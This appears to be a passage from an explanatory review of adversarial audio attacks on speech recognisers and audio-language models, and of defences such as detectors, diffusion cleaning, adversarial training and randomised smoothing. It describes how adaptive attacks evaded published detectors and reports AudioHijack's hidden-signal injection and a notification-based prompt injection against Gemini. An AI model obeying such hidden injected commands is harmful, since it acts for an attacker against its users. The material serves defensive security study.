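In one example, DeepSpeech transcribes an ordinary clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". It transcribes an adversarial clip as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half as "he goes cancer".

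With k = 1/2, the detector reached an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector would be less useful in practice than an AUC of 0.936 suggests. At that AUC, it could catch 86% of adversarial clips while wrongly flagging 14% of clean ones. If one recording in 10,000 were adversarial, it would then raise more than 1,600 false alarms for each adversarial clip it caught.

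Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. Altering only the first part of the recording worked in 2% of cases. Attacking the two parts separately and joining them failed, because the recogniser transcribed the joined clip differently from its parts. Their strongest attack searched for a perturbation that gave the right text for both the whole recording and its first part:

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Cut the detector used | AUC |
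| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.607 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.957 |
| 1/2 | Random, from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.665 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | Random, from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.785 |

When an attacker knew the cut, the detector did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues therefore recommended a random cut and concluded that this version was robust in every case, although 0.785 is well below 0.93.

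In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including this one, the only one for audio. They noticed that Yang and colleagues' attack sometimes failed even though it had no limit on the perturbation's size. An attacker with no limit can always drown out the original recording, so such a failure suggests that the search was weak rather than that the defence was strong.

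Tramèr and colleagues' own attack targeted the random version of the detector and covered three cuts at once. Every clip produced the target phrase and passed the detector. A 100% success rate is expected, since this attack had no size limit either, so the size of the perturbation is more informative. The median peak was 41 steps on a 16-bit scale without the detector and 46 with it, which means evading the detector required a perturbation only about 1 dB louder.

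### Why a symptom gives no assurance

A detector for a symptom, such as inconsistent timing, stops only the adversarial perturbations that show that symptom. It protects the model only if every perturbation that produces the attacker's sentence either shows the symptom or is too loud to be useful.

Testing the detector on existing attacks does not show whether this is so. An ordinary search isn't designed to avoid S, so nearly all its results may show the symptom even if T has countless members that don't. Yang and colleagues measured how often such a search ends up in S. Tramèr and colleagues looked for members of T outside S and found them about 1 dB away. A good explanation could have settled this beforehand by showing whether the attack's mechanism requires inconsistent timing. Without one, a defender can only ask people to attack the defence, and if they fail, it may be because they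 lacked effort or skill.

This is why *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for a final adaptive attack after the defence is complete, which it compares to evaluating a model on test data. But even a serious attempt can fall short. Most of the thirteen defences had already undergone some kind of adaptive evaluation.

A defence can also have a benefit that an adaptive attack's success rate doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues tested simple filters, including one that rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 256. Attackers who allowed for the rounding succeeded on 98% of LibriSpeech clips, but, as with Dompteur, the attack became much noisier. The perturbation's peak rose from 1.6% to 28% of the recording's (−36 to −11 dB). Yang and colleagues describe the increase as small enough for human ears to ignore, which seems unlikely at 28%.

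Looking inside the model does not remove the problem, because unusual activations are also a symptom. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, recorded the activations of one layer for hundreds of clean clips. For each unit, they computed a p-value, roughly the share of clean clips that activate the unit at least as strongly as the new clip does. Their search for the most anomalous group of units amounts to the score

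max over k of k · log(1/p₍ₖ₎)

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value. The score is high when many units are unusually active at once.

Akinwande and colleagues' anomaly detector reached an AUC of 0.973 on Common Voice and 0.982 on LibriSpeech in the best DeepSpeech layer. In another layer, the AUC on LibriSpeech was 0.038, so adversarial clips nearly always scored as less anomalous than clean ones. For Qin and colleagues' attack on Lingvo, the best of four layers reached only 0.755. Akinwande and colleagues had no rule for choosing the layer in advance, so the best figures are probably optimistic. They did not test an adaptive attack but argued that one would take an enormous amount of time, since Qin and colleagues' attack already took about ten hours per clip. That is a practical obstacle for some attackers, but an adaptive attack could still succeed.

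Symptom detectors are still useful against attackers who don't adapt. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model always produces the same distribution of recordings. A defender who has collected enough of these recordings can learn to recognise others from the same attack. A voice service could use such a detector to block copies of a known attack.

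### Cleaning recordings with diffusion models

More recent defences rely on a broader symptom, the difference between adversarial recordings and clean speech. *MDD* (2025) describes a detector for speaker verification systems, which use a person's voice to check their claimed identity. The detector uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise back into data in many small steps. MDD gradually masks parts of a spectrogram and adds noise, then the diffusion model rebuilds the spectrogram using a text input. Because the model has learned what clean speech looks like, the rebuilt spectrogram should no longer contain the perturbation. A second component classifies the recording as genuine or altered. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies diffusion-based cleaning to systems that detect fake speech.

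These methods assume only that noise and reconstruction will destroy the perturbation, and they require no theory of why it works. The assumption is plausible for perturbations that barely work, since even weak random noise destroyed the ones that Carlini and Wagner first made. An attacker who accounts for the cleaning when searching for a perturbation is a harder test.

Tramèr and colleagues ran such a test on a similar defence for images, ME-Net, which drops random pixels and estimates them from the rest. Under an attack like the one in ME-Net's own evaluation, the model still classified 35% of images correctly, or 50% in a version with adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each step of the attack over 40 random selections of pixels, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same network with adversarial training alone stays above 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. A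 diffusion model takes more computation to attack than ME-Net, but the same kind of averaging could overcome its randomness.

### Defences that need no account of the cause

Adversarial training adjusts the model's weights θ to do well on the worst perturbation within the limit:

minimise over θ the average of [max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

where y is the correct transcript. If training could find the true maximum, the model would be about as robust on its training recordings as its final loss indicates. In practice it uses a short search, because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, computing the exact robustness of a network is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. Tramèr and colleagues warn that if the search used in training often misses adversarial examples, the model will not resist an attacker with a better search. Adversarial training therefore guarantees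 nothing about future attacks.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. With a ten-step search, each training example needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. The gains on speech have been partial. Nafez and colleagues measured a benefit, but an attacker who built a defended copy of the public model undid much of it.

Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. It runs the model on many copies of the recording, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common output. Suppose that output has probability p. Adding a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ's length ‖δ‖. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates this output from all others, and the probability falls to

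Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability stays above one half, and the output stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The result holds for any network and any attack, including future ones. In 2022, Olivier and Raj called randomised smoothing the only strong, principled defence that researchers had adapted to speech recognition.

The guarantee is small for sound, however. For one second of speech, with noise at 40 dB below full scale (σ = 0.01) and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length is 0.01 · 2.33 ≈ 0.023. Spread evenly over 16,000 samples, that is 0.00018 per sample, or 75 dB below full scale. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak could change each sample by up to 0.01, so over one second the perturbation's length could reach 0.01 · √16,000 ≈ 1.26. Ruling out every such perturbation at p = 0.99 would take noise with σ = 0.54, more than half of full volume,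 which would drown the speech. Longer recordings would require even louder noise.

The guarantee is weaker still for sentences. If each of ten words stays the same under the noise 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole transcript stays the same only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, and the guaranteed length falls to about a ninth. If no single transcript appears more than half the time, this argument gives no guarantee. A recogniser could combine the noisy transcripts word by word, but then the guarantee for single outputs no longer applies directly.

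Noise and repetition also have drawbacks. In *SPIRIT*, weak white noise nearly tripled Qwen2-Audio's word errors. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, a defender must run one recording with added noise nearly 700 times and get the same output every time. That many runs could be acceptable for a bank that checks one spoken instruction, but hardly for a service that transcribes millions of hours of audio.

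### Demonstrations on current voice systems

Recent evidence on products comes mainly from researchers' demonstrations. In May 2026, a team from Zhejiang University, the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University presented AudioHijack, an attack that hides a signal in a podcast, video or call to make an audio-language model follow the attacker's instructions. Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) reports success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio. Defences such as checking the user's intent reduced the attack's effectiveness by only about 7%. According to Meng Chen, a doctoral student who led the work, the signal takes half an hour to make and works whatever the user says.

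Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* adds that the attackers needed a model's full weights, but the attack also worked on products from Microsoft and Mistral because many commercial systems use open models. If these products run on the same weights or fine-tuned versions of them, the attack's success on them is consistent with the poor transfer between separately trained recognisers. Microsoft replied that the study tested direct interactions with the model, and that developers can add safeguards to their applications. This is a fair limit on the result, because a model can produce a harmful instruction without someone's phone carrying it out.

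IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026) covers an attack on a deployed product, Google's Gemini voice assistant, that used text notifications rather than altered audio. The security company SafeBreach sent notifications with hidden instructions, some of them in links that the assistant does not read aloud. When the user heard a harmless question and said yes, Gemini could treat the answer as permission for something else, such as controlling devices in the home. SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google mitigated it that November.

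Both cases are demonstrations with no known victims. Real attacks could be hard to recognise. A service that keeps only transcripts would store the attacker's sentence as if the user had spoken it. Even if the audio were kept, someone who replayed it might hear nothing unusual. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody uses such attacks.

### Do real attackers need faint perturbations?

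The Gemini case supports an objection that Gilmer and colleagues raised in 2018. They looked for a real system where an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Faint perturbations are useful to attackers in some situations, but rarely necessary. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

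Gilmer and colleagues discuss how an attacker might hide a command to a voice assistant in a voicemail or a television advertisement. Making the command faint matters only if someone is listening who would otherwise become suspicious, and if the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. If the attacker doesn't mind a spoken confirmation, they probably don't mind a strange noise either. Even with a suspicious listener, the recording only has to be plausible, as Travers and colleagues later argued.

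Assistants that browse the web and send messages on their own make these conditions more realistic than they were in 2018, because a command hidden in a background video may take effect without any audible reply. But Gilmer and colleagues' main point, that attackers will use the easiest method available, still holds, and a text message may be easier than an optimised waveform. Explaining inaudible perturbations is therefore probably not the most urgent task in securing voice products. It still matters why a model outputs words that nobody spoke, because the same question applies to a loud burst of noise.

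Engineers can also make systems safer without knowing why the attacks work. They can require confirmation on a screen before a payment, limit what a spoken command may do, or ignore commands that come from a video. These measures work whatever the cause of the wrong transcript, but they restrict what users can do, and they don't help where the transcript itself is the product, as in a court record or a doctor's notes. Randomised smoothing also needs no theory of the cause, and it provides a mathematical guarantee.

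An explanation could let a defender guarantee robustness with less noise. Smoothing protects against perturbations in all 16,000 directions of a one-second recording. If attacks could use only 160 known directions, a defender could add noise in those alone, with the same σ and a hundredth of the total power (20 dB less). But new attacks on Qwen2-Audio still usually succeeded when they could use only a random half of the spectrum, so there may be too many exploitable directions for this to help much.

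### Who gains from an explanation

The same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. Defenders who know that some perturbations depend on the frame boundaries can start each recording at a random offset, which should disable those perturbations with almost no effect on the recognition of ordinary speech. But attackers who know this can make perturbations that work at any offset, as Dörr and colleagues did, and the random offset then gives little protection.

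Explanations are probably more useful to defenders than to attackers overall. An attacker with a model's weights can check whether each attempt worked, and needs only one perturbation that does. A defender has to prepare for perturbations that nobody has made yet, so it cannot test them. But explanations become more useful to attackers when they cannot test perturbations on the target, for example because the model is private or the sound has to cross an unfamiliar room. An explanation could then replace the feedback they lack.

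Whether an explanation would help attackers or defenders more also depends on which patterns it identifies. Defenders can remove patterns that a recogniser does not need, such as the frequencies above 7 kHz in the spoken-digit experiments, and attackers then have to exploit others. But if every accurate recogniser needs the patterns, defenders cannot remove them without losing accuracy, and attackers learn which perturbations are likely to work on models they have never seen.
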